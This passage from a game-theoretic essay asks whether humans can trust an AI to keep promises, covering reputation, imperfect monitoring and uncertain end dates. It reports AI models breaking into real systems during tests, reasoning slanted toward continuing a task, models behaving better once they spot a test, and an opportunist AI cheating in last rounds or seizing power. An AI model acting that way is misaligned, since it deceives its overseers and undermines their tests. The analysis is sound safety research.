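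Humans rarely collect this evidence, though, because they often refuse to rely on the AI near the end. Even if the AI is a keeper, the chance that they trust it through all six of those rounds is 1 in 243.

Real systems make mistakes, which makes their records more informative. If an opportunist would break one in 20 early promises through carelessness or impatience, 93 kept promises would raise p from 1 percent to 54 percent. If it would break only one in 100, they would raise p to 2.5 percent, and if one in 1,000, to 1.1 percent. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about an AI's motives when the AI is more skilled.

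An AI's breach of trust can reveal something about its motives even when its good conduct doesn't. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after some of its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. As far as Anthropic could tell, those models were recklessly pursuing the tasks they had been given. An AI waiting to betray humans for a larger gain would have tried harder not to be caught.

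### The honest car dealer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think bargains with a future superintelligence fail because humans can't tell which AIs would honor them. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they imagine that an AI humans could still shut down offers to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a wonderful human future if humans let it become a superintelligence. Even if the AI could bind itself, humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what it would want once it was smarter. They conclude in *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?* that the AI has no incentive to follow through, since "humanity treats betrayers and dealkeepers alike".

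Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. The buyer gains $2,000 if the car works and loses $8,000 if it doesn't, so the trust threshold, the chance of a working car at which the buyer breaks even, is 80 percent. If the buyer can't tell good cars from bad and thinks fewer than 80 percent of them work, even an honest dealer can't make a sale. Some dealers might be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would probably treat humans the way such a dealer treats gullible customers.

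The promise game supports part of this argument. An opportunist earns 378 on average over the 100 rounds, and nearly all of that depends on humans thinking it might be a keeper. An actual keeper earns slightly less, 377.997. The difference is so small because humans rarely trust the AI in the last round, the only round where an opportunist strictly prefers to cheat. The difference becomes large if the AI can seize a prize of 1,000 at the end without being trusted, since a keeper that had promised not to do so would give up the whole 1,000.

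An opportunist still has a reason to keep some of its promises, and it keeps the first 93 to protect later trade. The argument from indistinguishability is strongest against the deal that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which humans give up all their power at once and the AI does its part afterward. That is a last-round promise, and humans should accept it only if p is already above the trust threshold.

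A test that could tell keepers from opportunists would change the AI's incentives as well as the humans' beliefs. Suppose humans free only an AI that passes the test, keepers always pass, and the deal requires the AI to give humans half of what it gains. A keeper ends up with half, while an opportunist ends up with everything if it passes and nothing if it fails. If the test catches more than half of all opportunists, an opportunist does worse on average than a keeper, so an AI that could turn itself into a keeper would want to do so. If the deal gave humans only a tenth, a test that caught more than 10 percent of opportunists would be enough.

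Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one agent could in principle check another's motives, and they think two superintelligences could read each other's reasoning well enough to do it. They doubt that humans could. An AI might offer tools for checking its motives, but humans would have to know that the tools were sound. The tools would also have to predict what the AI will want after it becomes a superintelligence, which the AI itself may not know.

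### When humans see only the results

We have assumed so far that humans notice every broken promise. In practice, they might see only the outcome. If an AI promises to do its best on a cancer drug and the drug fails, the AI may have broken its promise, or it may have done its best and failed anyway.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies reputations of this kind in games with no last round. A long-lived player deals with a series of short-lived ones, who see only a noisy signal of what it did. The paper proves that if the long-lived player is an opportunist, the others almost surely find out eventually.

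Suppose an opportunist kept every promise. It would then behave exactly like a keeper, so humans would put any bad result down to bad luck. Their trust wouldn't depend on results, and the opportunist could cheat without losing it. An opportunist must therefore cheat at least some of the time. Each breach barely damages its reputation, but together the breaches make bad results slightly more common than they would be with a keeper, and humans eventually notice.

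Humans can take a very long time to detect an AI that occasionally breaks its promises. Suppose a project turns out well 90 percent of the time if the AI keeps its promise and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. An opportunist that cheats in one round out of ten then gets good results 86 percent of the time. If humans judge only by results and start out 50 percent confident that the AI always keeps its promises, one bad result lowers their confidence only to 42 percent, and eight good ones more than make up for that. If the AI is an opportunist, their confidence would take about 570 rounds on average to fall to 1 percent.

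Humans learn more about the AI's motives in the long run when they see its conduct less clearly. If they can see every breach, an opportunistic AI may behave exactly like one committed to keeping its promises, and Cripps and colleagues note that its reputation can then last forever. Imperfect monitoring tempts the opportunist into small betrayals that eventually reveal its motives. But humans suffer those betrayals in the meantime, and a relationship with a last round might end before they learn enough to matter.

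The proof also assumes that, given enough observations, humans could identify the AI's conduct from how often results are good or bad. This seems reasonable for a shop or a contractor, but a superintelligence might find ways to cheat that don't change those frequencies while humans are watching, such as hiding a flaw that will matter only years later. It could then keep its reputation however many promises it broke.

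### Whose reputation is it?

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last if something keeps renewing the doubt about a player's type. They point to models in which the type can change over time. For instance, a firm might change owners without its customers noticing.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each round that a new AI replaces the current one without humans noticing, and that 1 percent of new AIs are keepers. Before they look at any new evidence, humans should then revise p to

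0.99p + 0.01 × 0.01.

If humans were certain today that the AI was a keeper, p would fall to 99.01 percent after one round and about 50 percent after 70, provided that an opportunist would have kept every promise in between. A last-round promise with a trust threshold of 99.9 percent would be too risky after a single round. Because the AI might change, p also never stays at zero. An AI that breaks a promise might be trusted again, though with these figures p would still be only about half a percent after 70 rounds.

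Language models change in much this way. Companies update them without changing their names, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that a change of character can easily go unnoticed. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model answered questions about self-interest, human oversight and dangerous requests no differently from a model trained only on good advice. Its answers changed only when the harmful share reached 90 percent. But measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did its answers when Kaplan switched off its usual step-by-step reasoning.

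The model wasn't plotting, as its written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers. Kaplan also induced the change deliberately, in a model far smaller than the leading ones. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an AI by its record, because users would have seen the same name and much the same conduct even though the tendencies behind that conduct had changed.

This problem is more serious if the AI improves itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the weaker AI to a four-year-old whose promises don't feel binding to the adult that child becomes. The weaker AI may be sincere, but a different mind will decide whether to honor its word. If each upgrade had a 5 percent chance of turning a keeper into an opportunist, and no upgrade did the reverse, an AI that began as a keeper would have a 36 percent chance of still being one after 20 upgrades. Humans might see no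 difference in its conduct, because a new opportunist would have a strong reason to protect the reputation it inherited.

### Looking for evidence outside the record

If the AI's conduct can't raise p, something else would have to. The simplest candidate is what the AI says about itself, but that can't raise p either, because an opportunist would also claim to be a keeper, so x in Bayes' rule is again 1.

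Statements can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive. Anthropic first attributed the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests to Claude's belief that its targets were simulated, because Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. The company withdrew that explanation in September 2026, after rerunning parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased toward whatever let the model continue its task. An automated monitor that read the reasoning would have missed the incident, because it also judged that nothing real was at stake.

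Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might provide better evidence. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signs that all six models they studied distinguish tests from ordinary use. These signs hardly matched what the models wrote, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no hint that it recognized a test. Internal measurements can therefore detect something that a model doesn't mention, but they are far from showing what it would do in a situation that has never arisen. Anthropic describes its own interpretability evidence on the Mythos 5 incident as weak.

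If p is 1 percent before the test and every keeper passes, the test must let through no more than one opportunist in 99 for a pass to raise p to 50 percent. For a pass to raise p to 99.9 percent, the test must let through no more than about one in 99,000. Nobody has shown that any current method comes close to that accuracy for an AI's long-term motives.

Training is the remaining source of evidence. If developers knew that their methods usually produced keepers, p would start high and humans would need much less other evidence. But to find out how often a method works, developers would need a way to recognize a keeper. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that shows how this can go wrong. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways too. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still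 misbehaved as an agent.

### Behavior under test

Developers mostly judge a model by testing it, but they can learn about its motives this way only if it would behave the same when it mattered. Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of both. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest was the best at telling them apart.

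The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in some experiments, making a model more or less aware of being tested changed its safety-related behavior, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. In other experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested made little difference to the answers.

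A more worrying recent result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested two versions of Anthropic's model Fable on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the newer version's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. The older version's rate fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the newer model is better than the older one at behaving well when it knows its behavior is being measured.

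Anthropic's own audits of the closely related Mythos 5.2 provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, internal measurements linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure was between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without that awareness.

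More testing of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that average test scores can't show how far a model's behavior in tests differs from its behavior in use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

None of this shows that current models are opportunists. A model might behave better in tests because its training rewarded good behavior in situations that look like tests. But an opportunist in the promise game needs to recognize only the tests that fake an ending, because it keeps its promises in both tests and real use until the end approaches. Suppose humans stage situations in which the AI seems able to take a prize of 1,000, and an AI that falls for one loses 400 in future trade. It would hold back only if it thought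 there was at least a 71 percent chance that the opportunity was staged. An AI that is better at spotting tests can take a real opportunity with less fear that it is staged.

### Could there be a keeper at all?

If neither conduct nor tests can reveal much about an AI's motives, a lot depends on how plausible keepers are. The best argument that they are possible starts from people. Some humans would probably keep a promise they would gain by breaking, even to aliens who could never punish them. They would only need to be unwilling to lie and able to bind themselves to a decision. If the aliens asked such a person whether she would honor a bargain, she could truthfully say no, or she could commit herself and truthfully say yes. She would commit if she preferred the bargain to nothing. An AI with the same two traits could keep its promises to humans without sharing their values or even liking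 them.

Humans might therefore look for an honorable AI of roughly human ability and offer it a deal. The AI could become more powerful and keep half the universe's resources if it prevented anyone from building dangerous AI for 1,000 years and otherwise left humans alone. The promise matters because even an honorable AI might have no reason to be so generous if it hadn't promised. But it doesn't help humans choose between candidates, because dishonorable AIs would agree to the deal too.

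A very rough estimate of how rare such minds might be starts by assuming that creatures about as intelligent as humans evolve on many planets, and that on one planet in 100 they are at least as honorable as humans. If 100 out of 10 billion humans would keep this kind of promise, then about one creature in 10 billion would too. Probably far fewer would happen to share human values in detail. But humans would need a test that wrongly passed no more than about one candidate in 10 billion for a candidate that passed to have even odds of being such a mind.

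The value of p could be much higher than one in 10 billion, because developers don't have to pick minds at random. Language models learn from human writing, which has many examples of people keeping their word, and developers train them to be honest. The same training could also produce systems that are very good at sounding honorable, which would make the test harder to build.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI real honor. They argue that people evolved a general dislike of cheating because a good reputation was useful and natural selection couldn't easily limit honesty to the cases where it helped. Training is a different process, so it would probably produce different shortcuts. Even human honor often fails when one side becomes much stronger. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe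 those powers as having reached the last round of their game. They add that many rulers did reward foreign supporters generously, so the historical record is mixed.

An AI's honor might also depend on dealing with similar minds. It could be honest with other AIs, because it needs to plan with them and they would catch it lying, but not with humans. Or it might come to see an old promise as wrong. A person who promised aliens half the universe, and later learned that they ate their own children, might feel obliged to break her promise. A superintelligence could discover something about humans that it found equally appalling.

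One reply is that the AI may not have to change very much. A mind of human ability that ran 100 times faster and could copy itself might be powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI, and it could promise not to improve itself further until it had done so. This would reduce the risk that the promise was lost as the AI changed. It would also be easier to trust an AI that was still fairly close to human than a superintelligence that no longer needed humans.

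## Does it help if the end date is uncertain, or if there is no last day?

Suppose that after every round there is a 1 percent chance that humans stop being useful to the AI and trade ends for good. Neither side can tell in advance which round will be the last. Trade lasts 100 rounds on average. If both sides knew it would last exactly 100 rounds, it would unravel from the start. With the random ending, trade can continue until humans stop being useful.

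The chance that this round is the last, given that the relationship has lasted until now, is the hazard, h. A constant hazard works like extra discounting. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, point out that the discount factor can be read as the chance that the game continues. An AI that discounts the next round by δ, and thinks it will happen with probability 1 − h, multiplies its value by δ(1 − h). If humans rely on the AI until it first breaks a promise and never again after that, it keeps its promises as long as

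δ(1 − h) ≥ g/(v + g).

With v = 4, g = 2 and no other discounting, the bargain can hold with a hazard as high as two thirds. At that hazard, the AI expects another half a round, worth 2, which equals what it would gain by cheating. If it could gain 1,000 by cheating, the hazard could be no more than about 0.4 percent.

Trade doesn't unravel here because the AI faces the same future in round 500 as in round 1, so there is no round from which backward induction can start. A rising hazard is more dangerous. In an example like one of Benoît and Krishna's, the hazard starts near zero and climbs toward 50 percent without ever reaching it. Future trade is worth a great deal to the AI at first, but its value falls toward 4, always staying above it. Cooperation can last if g is 4, but not if g is 5, even if the hazard takes a million rounds to climb. With g at 5, everyone can work out the round from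 which even permanent trust would be worth less to the AI than cheating once, and trade unravels backward from that round.

An unpredictable ending doesn't protect humans from an AI that can take the prize G without being trusted. The AI can keep trading until v drops to zero, whenever that happens, and then take G.

### A latest possible date

Now suppose everyone also knows that trade can't continue past round 10,000. Trade then unravels from round 1, even if it has a 1 percent chance of ending each round and so only about a 2 in 10^44 chance of getting that far.

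Humans stay away in round 10,000, as in any known last round. If they are certain to stay away in every round after an earlier round t, the chance that there will be a round t + 1 makes no difference to the AI. It would therefore cheat in round t, so humans stay away then too. By the same reasoning, they stay away in every earlier round, back to round 1.

Trade can unravel even without a latest possible end date. In *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, Arribas and Urbano (2000) study players who share a probability distribution over the length of the game, and find that cooperation is possible under some conditions on that distribution. In the promise game, cooperation fails if the distribution is a bell curve. Suppose both sides expect trade to end around round 100, with a standard deviation of 10 rounds. The curve never reaches zero, but the hazard, which is the chance that trade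 ends in a given round if it has lasted until then, keeps rising and passes two thirds a little after round 200. From then on the AI would cheat even if staying honest would win it trust forever, so the unraveling starts there, even though the chance that trade lasts that long is less than one in 10^26. Trade could continue under a longer-tailed curve whose hazard levels off at a few percent.

Players' beliefs about rounds they will almost certainly never reach affect today's trade only because the players are certain of everything else. If b = L = 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the AI is a keeper, an opportunist might cheat only in the last seven rounds before round 10,000. A remote latest date is therefore close to harmless in practice.

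The latest date also has to be common knowledge for cooperation to unravel. *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault, 1997) considers two players who each know an upper limit on the length of the game but think the other might overestimate the length. It shows that they can still cooperate if they are patient enough and enough rounds remain.

### When only the AI knows the date

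The AI may well foresee the end of human usefulness before humans do. Suppose it learns at the start that round T will be the last, while humans know only the chance that each round, once reached, will be the last. They rely on the AI until it first breaks a promise.

In round T the AI cheats, because it has no future gains to lose. In round T − 1, it can earn 10 in total by keeping its promise (4) and then cheating in the last round (6), or only 6 by cheating now. It therefore keeps its promise, and it has even more reason to do so in earlier rounds. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, finds the same pattern for two partners who each know privately when they will leave. If their leaving dates are independent, both can cooperate until the last period. A partner who is about to leave keeps working in her second-last period, because the other partner probably expects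 to stay longer and will reward her work.

Humans know that the AI will betray them in the last round, but not which round that is. In any given round they gain b with probability 1 − h and lose L with probability h. They should rely on the AI as long as

h ≤ b/(b + L).

| Loss from a betrayal | Highest hazard humans should accept | Average length of trade at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| L = b | 50% | 2 rounds |
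| L = 3b | 25% | 4 rounds |
| L = 99b | 1% | 100 rounds |
| L = 999b | 0.1% | 1,000 rounds |

With b = 2, L = 6 and a hazard of 1 percent, humans can expect 99 kept promises and one betrayal, for a total of 198 − 6 = 192. If the date were common knowledge, they would get nothing, so their ignorance of it helps them as well as the AI.

If humans lose 999 times as much from a betrayal as they gain from a kept promise, a hazard of 1 percent per round is too high, because 99 kept promises make up for only about a tenth of the loss. Humans would break even at 0.1 percent. If a round is a month, they would have to expect trade to last about 83 years.

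The hazard must also stay below the limit. Suppose it is 1 percent in round 1, 2 percent in round 2 and so on, with b = 2 and L = 6. Humans would leave after round 25, when the hazard passes the 25 percent limit. Since everyone can foresee this, round 25 is in effect the last round, and the AI would cheat in it even if it knew that humans would stay useful until round 60. Trade then unravels from round 25, even though humans never learn the actual end date.

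### When both sides know, but not that both know

Cooperation can still survive if humans learn roughly when trade will end. For example, let b = 2 and L = 1, so that humans rely on a promise if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the AI will keep it. The AI knows the last round exactly. Humans hear that it is one of two consecutive rounds, such as "10 or 11", and consider both about equally likely. The AI doesn't know which pair they heard. If the last round is 10, they are equally likely to have heard "9 or 10" or "10 or 11".

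Humans who heard "10 or 11" rely on the AI in round 10, because there is about an even chance that it will keep its promise, but they don't rely on it in round 11. In round 9, an AI that knows round 10 will be the last sees an even chance that humans will still trust it in round 10. Keeping its promise in round 9 earns it 4 plus half of 6, or 7 on average, and cheating earns it 6. So it keeps every promise until round 10.

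Both sides know almost exactly when trade will end, but each is less sure what the other knows. Humans who heard "10 or 11" are sure that trade will end by round 11. They think the AI may know the last round is 11, and an AI that knew this would think humans might have heard "11 or 12". Humans who had heard that would think the AI might know the last round is 12. Each step adds another round, so no latest date is common knowledge. If everyone knew that trade couldn't continue past round 1,000, the chain would stop there and the earlier proof would apply.

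The more humans would lose from a betrayal, the less certain they must be of the end date. If neither side randomizes, the range of possible end dates they are told must span at least about (b + L)/b rounds. That is 4 rounds when L is 3b and 1,000 rounds when L is 999b.

Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007), in *Time to Defect*, use a similar arrangement in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives a number, and the larger of the two is the true length of the game. Each thinks the other's number is equally likely to be higher or lower than their own by a fixed amount. A player who receives 30 might think the other received 25 or 35. Both can then cooperate until the round each believes is the last. But defecting throughout is also an equilibrium, so uncertainty about the date makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

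Larry Samuelson had shown in 1987 that private information about the number of rounds can be enough for cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. He considered this a more plausible assumption than complete ignorance of the length. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, showed how little uncertainty is needed. In a long enough game, players can come close to any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee themselves, even if their knowledge of the length, T, is very nearly common knowledge:

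- The players always know T to within K rounds. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, K is just 1.
- With probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is "mutual of order εT". Order 1 means that both know T, order 2 means that both also know that both know it, and so on.
- The chance that T is far from its average is extremely small.

In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε at 1 percent, both players would know the exact length 99 percent of the time, and the chain of "I know that you know" would have ten links.

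Backward induction uses up two links for each round it undoes, so a chain of ten would undo only about five of the 1,000 rounds. In the promise game, the AI cheats in round T because it knows that this round is the last. Humans stay away in round T only if they know that the AI knows this. The AI cheats in round T − 1 only if it knows that humans know this about it, and humans stay away in that round only if they know that it does.

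Cooperation can also survive if the AI is almost certain that humans know the date. Salmi shows this in a version of her model where one partner knows when she will leave and the other has probably, but not certainly, found out. The same idea works in the promise game with v = 4 and g = 2. Suppose the AI knows the last round and thinks there is a 99 percent chance that humans know it too. Humans who don't know the date keep relying on the AI as long as it keeps its promises, provided the hazard is low enough. Humans who do know can gain by acting as if they didn't.

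The AI is willing to keep a promise if the chance that humans will trust it again in the next round is at least g/(v + g), or one third. Only humans who don't know the end date would trust it in the last round, so the chance of trust in that round is 1 percent. That chance can triple with each earlier round, to 3, 9, 27 and 81 percent, and then reaches 100 percent. The AI is therefore certain to keep its promises until five rounds remain. If it were 99.9999 percent sure that humans knew the date, it would still be certain to keep them until 13 rounds remained.

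This resembles the model of doubt about the AI's motives, except that here humans have the reputation to protect. By continuing to trust the AI, they lead it to think it more likely that they don't know when the end will come. Salmi expects cooperation to break down earlier if the partners' leaving dates become more synchronized over time, or if each partner learns the other's date by waiting. Cooperation between humans and the AI could also break down earlier if the end of human usefulness becomes easier for everyone to see as it approaches.

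### A future that fades but never ends

A relationship can also have no last round but become ever less likely to continue. Suppose δ(t), the chance that trade lasts another round after round t, falls toward zero without reaching it. If the AI always gains at least some fixed amount by cheating, trade still unravels. Benoît and Krishna explain that once δ(t) is low enough, no threat of future losses can outweigh that gain.

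Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, found that in an important class of games, cooperation can survive even as the chance of another round falls toward zero, because players can scale their cooperation down. Let e be the size of a deal, from 0 to 1, and suppose the AI gains e if it keeps its promise and e + e² if it breaks it. A full-size deal is then worth 1 to the AI, and cheating adds another 1. At a tenth of that size, the deal is worth 0.1, and cheating adds only 0.01.

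The temptation shrinks faster than the benefit because the first bit of extra effort is often very little burden. Suppose the AI promises to take more care over a task than it would choose to take for its own sake. Near the level it prefers, slightly more or less care makes almost no difference to it. Each further increase is a greater burden than the last, and the total burden grows roughly with the square of the extra care.

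When δ(t) is small, nearly all the value of future trade lies in the next round. The AI will therefore keep its promise in round t if

e(t)² ≤ δ(t) × e(t+1).

This limits how fast δ(t) can fall. Let y(t) = −ln e(t), which grows as the deal shrinks. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

y(t+1) ≤ 2y(t) + ln δ(t).

Dividing each round's condition by 2^(t+1), adding them up from round 1, and using the fact that y is never negative gives

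y(1) ≥ −[½ ln δ(1) + ¼ ln δ(2) + ⅛ ln δ(3) + …].

A small enough deal in round 1 works if the sum in brackets is finite, but no deal is small enough if the sum goes to minus infinity. When the sum is finite, the condition for each round gives the sizes of the later deals. This agrees with the exact condition that Benoît and Krishna report from Bernheim and Dasgupta's paper, that the sum of 2^(−t) ln δ(t) must stay above minus infinity.

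The condition allows the chance of another round to fall very rapidly, such as from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, adding one zero each round. It rules out a decline in which the number of zeros doubles each round, such as from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million.

The deals the AI would still honor during such a decline are tiny, but they can support much larger deals before it begins. Suppose trade is certain to continue through round 21, and after that the chance of another round falls to 10 percent, then 1 percent, then 0.1 percent, and so on. The table shows deal sizes the AI would honor, given the value of all later rounds.

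| Round | Chance of another round | Size of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and earlier | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 100% | 67% |
| 19 | 100% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 21 | 10% | 1% |
| 22 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If everyone knew that round 21 was the last, no one would trade in any round. But a 10 percent chance of a very small deal in round 22, with the prospect of even smaller ones after it, is enough to support full-size deals through round 17.

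This arrangement fails if the AI can gain a fixed prize by cheating. Making its deals with humans smaller doesn't reduce what humans own, so if it could gain G by taking everything, the temptation would still be G when the deal was worth almost nothing. A minimum deal size causes a similar problem. If no deal can be worth less than a cent, the gain from cheating can't keep shrinking, and cooperation unravels again. So this result may help with small breaches of trust in a long decline, but not with a takeover.

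### AGI in 2027, 2028 or 2050

Public forecasts of AI progress affect how high humans think the hazard is and what each side thinks the other knows. Recent forecasts differ widely. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, while LEAP, a panel of experts and successful forecasters, gives a median date of 2050 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

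These forecasts have very different consequences if AGI would end human usefulness at once and only the AI would know when. If the risk of that happening is the same every month, Legg's estimate puts it at nearly 8 percent a month, and LEAP's median puts it at about 0.24 percent. If a round is a month, humans who believed Legg should rely on the AI only if they would lose less than about 12 times as much from a betrayal as they would gain from a kept promise. Humans who believed LEAP could accept a loss of about 400 times the gain. Both monthly risks are probably too high, since humans may stay useful long after AGI.

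Recent experience gives some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Successful forecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had also been too cautious. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, but the results are a reason to take a high hazard seriously.

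A forecast can end trade even if it doesn't give the exact end date. If everyone believes the hazard will pass humans' limit in 2029, everyone can foresee that humans will withdraw then, and trade can unravel backward from that point. If the hazard stayed the same each month, trade wouldn't unravel this way.

Publishing a forecast can also make it common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* describes an announcement that made a fact common knowledge among a group of students who all knew it already. Before a public announcement, the AI and humans might both know that human labor will be worthless to the AI by 2035, without either side being sure what the other knew. Afterward, both would know that both had heard it. Salmi suggests that an organization may preserve more cooperation by telling employees privately about an upcoming change than by announcing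 it publicly.

For now, the forecasts are too far apart to have this effect. Everyone can see that forecasters disagree by decades and use different definitions, so no particular date becomes common knowledge. The risk would grow if the forecasts converged on a narrow range of dates that everyone found convincing.

Salib said on AXRP that it matters a lot that it not be obvious that human comparative advantage will run out. Filan asked whether humans should then avoid looking into the question, or perhaps look into it and hide the results from the AI. Salib considered leaving it alone, but concluded that humans should probably learn more, because this would help them shape the future. He also said that both sides need to think trade could continue indefinitely. The promise game requires less, since an AI that knows the end date can still have a reason to keep its promises until the last round.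 Hiding the results from a superintelligence would achieve little if it could make better forecasts itself.

The AI would normally want to know the date without humans knowing it. With a hazard of 1 percent, b = 2 and L = 6, it earns 402 on average if only it knows the date, 400 if nobody knows, and nothing if the date is common knowledge. It gains far more from humans' ignorance than from its own knowledge. Its forecasts are therefore poor evidence about the date, because it would have reason to predict a distant end whatever it knew.

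When a betrayal would be very harmful, the AI might prefer not to know the date either. If L is 999b and the hazard is 1 percent, humans won't deal with an AI that knows when the end will come. They could safely deal with one that doesn't, because it would keep its promises even in the last round. That AI would earn 400 on average, but it would have to convince humans that it didn't know the date and wouldn't find out later. In a 2019 experiment, Bruttel and three colleagues let people choose not to learn when a prisoner's dilemma would end. Pairs who didn't know avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, especially if they didn't know that the other player had also chosen not to learn the end date.

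An AI that could take everything without humans' trust would have less to lose if the end date were public, because humans with no defense would do best to keep trading anyway. It would have more reason to hide the date earlier on, while humans could still shut it down.

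## What do people and language models do as a known end approaches?

In experiments, people usually learn to defect in a known last round. They are much slower to give up on the rounds before it.

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 people play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new anonymous opponent. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. Over the 25 games, they stopped cooperating earlier, as backward induction would suggest. But when James Andreoni and John Miller ran ten-round games in 1993, players seemed to start defecting later as they gained experience. The first defection came in round 1.5 on average in participants' first game, and in round 5.5 in their last.

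*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) offers a way to reconcile these results, based on a reanalysis of five earlier experiments with 340 participants and a new experiment. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a simpler plan. They cooperate until a chosen round, unless the other player defects first, and defect from then on. Someone who means to cooperate for four rounds but often slips will seem to grow more cooperative as the slips stop, even if the plan never changes. Players also gradually learn to choose an earlier round, because the best reply to a partner who will defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4. Both kinds of learning affect the average round of first defection, so it can move earlier or later.

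In the new experiment, students at New York University each played 20 or 30 games and knew how many rounds each game would last. Some played four-round games and others eight-round games, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or hard. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation dropped sharply after round 6 at first, and after round 4 or 5 by the end of the session. In games that didn't break down immediately, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Yet cooperation in round 1 rose from 80 percent in the first 15 games to 88 percent in the rest.

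### Why longer games start better

Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. If so, we could infer little from the result about a superintelligence, which can. Embrey and colleagues tested a different explanation, that longer games make cooperation worth more.

In the easy game, two cooperators get 51 points each per round and two defectors get 39. A lone defector gets 63, and the victim gets 22. Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects. Over eight rounds with a partner who also cooperates until the other player defects, cooperating earns 408 and defecting earns 336, a difference of 72. With a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 17 less than defecting. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(17 + 72),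 or 19 percent. In a four-round game, the gain from cooperating with a cooperative partner is only 24, so the chance has to be above 41 percent.

In the hard game, a lone defector gets 87 and the victim gets 5. The table compares the break-even chance in each version with what people did from their 16th game on.

| Version | Break-even chance of a cooperative partner | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in the last round |
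|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle versions have the same break-even chance, but one requires twice as many steps of backward induction. If those steps were what kept people from defecting, the eight-round version should have produced clearly more cooperation. The difference in round 1 cooperation wasn't statistically significant, although an experiment with only three sessions per version might miss a modest effect.

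This suggests that a longer game could also help with a partner who reasons perfectly, as it does in the model of doubt about the AI's motives. But players must still think that some partners are cooperative. In these games they learned about that from experience, while humans dealing with an AI may get only one last round to learn from.

### Twenty days of the same game

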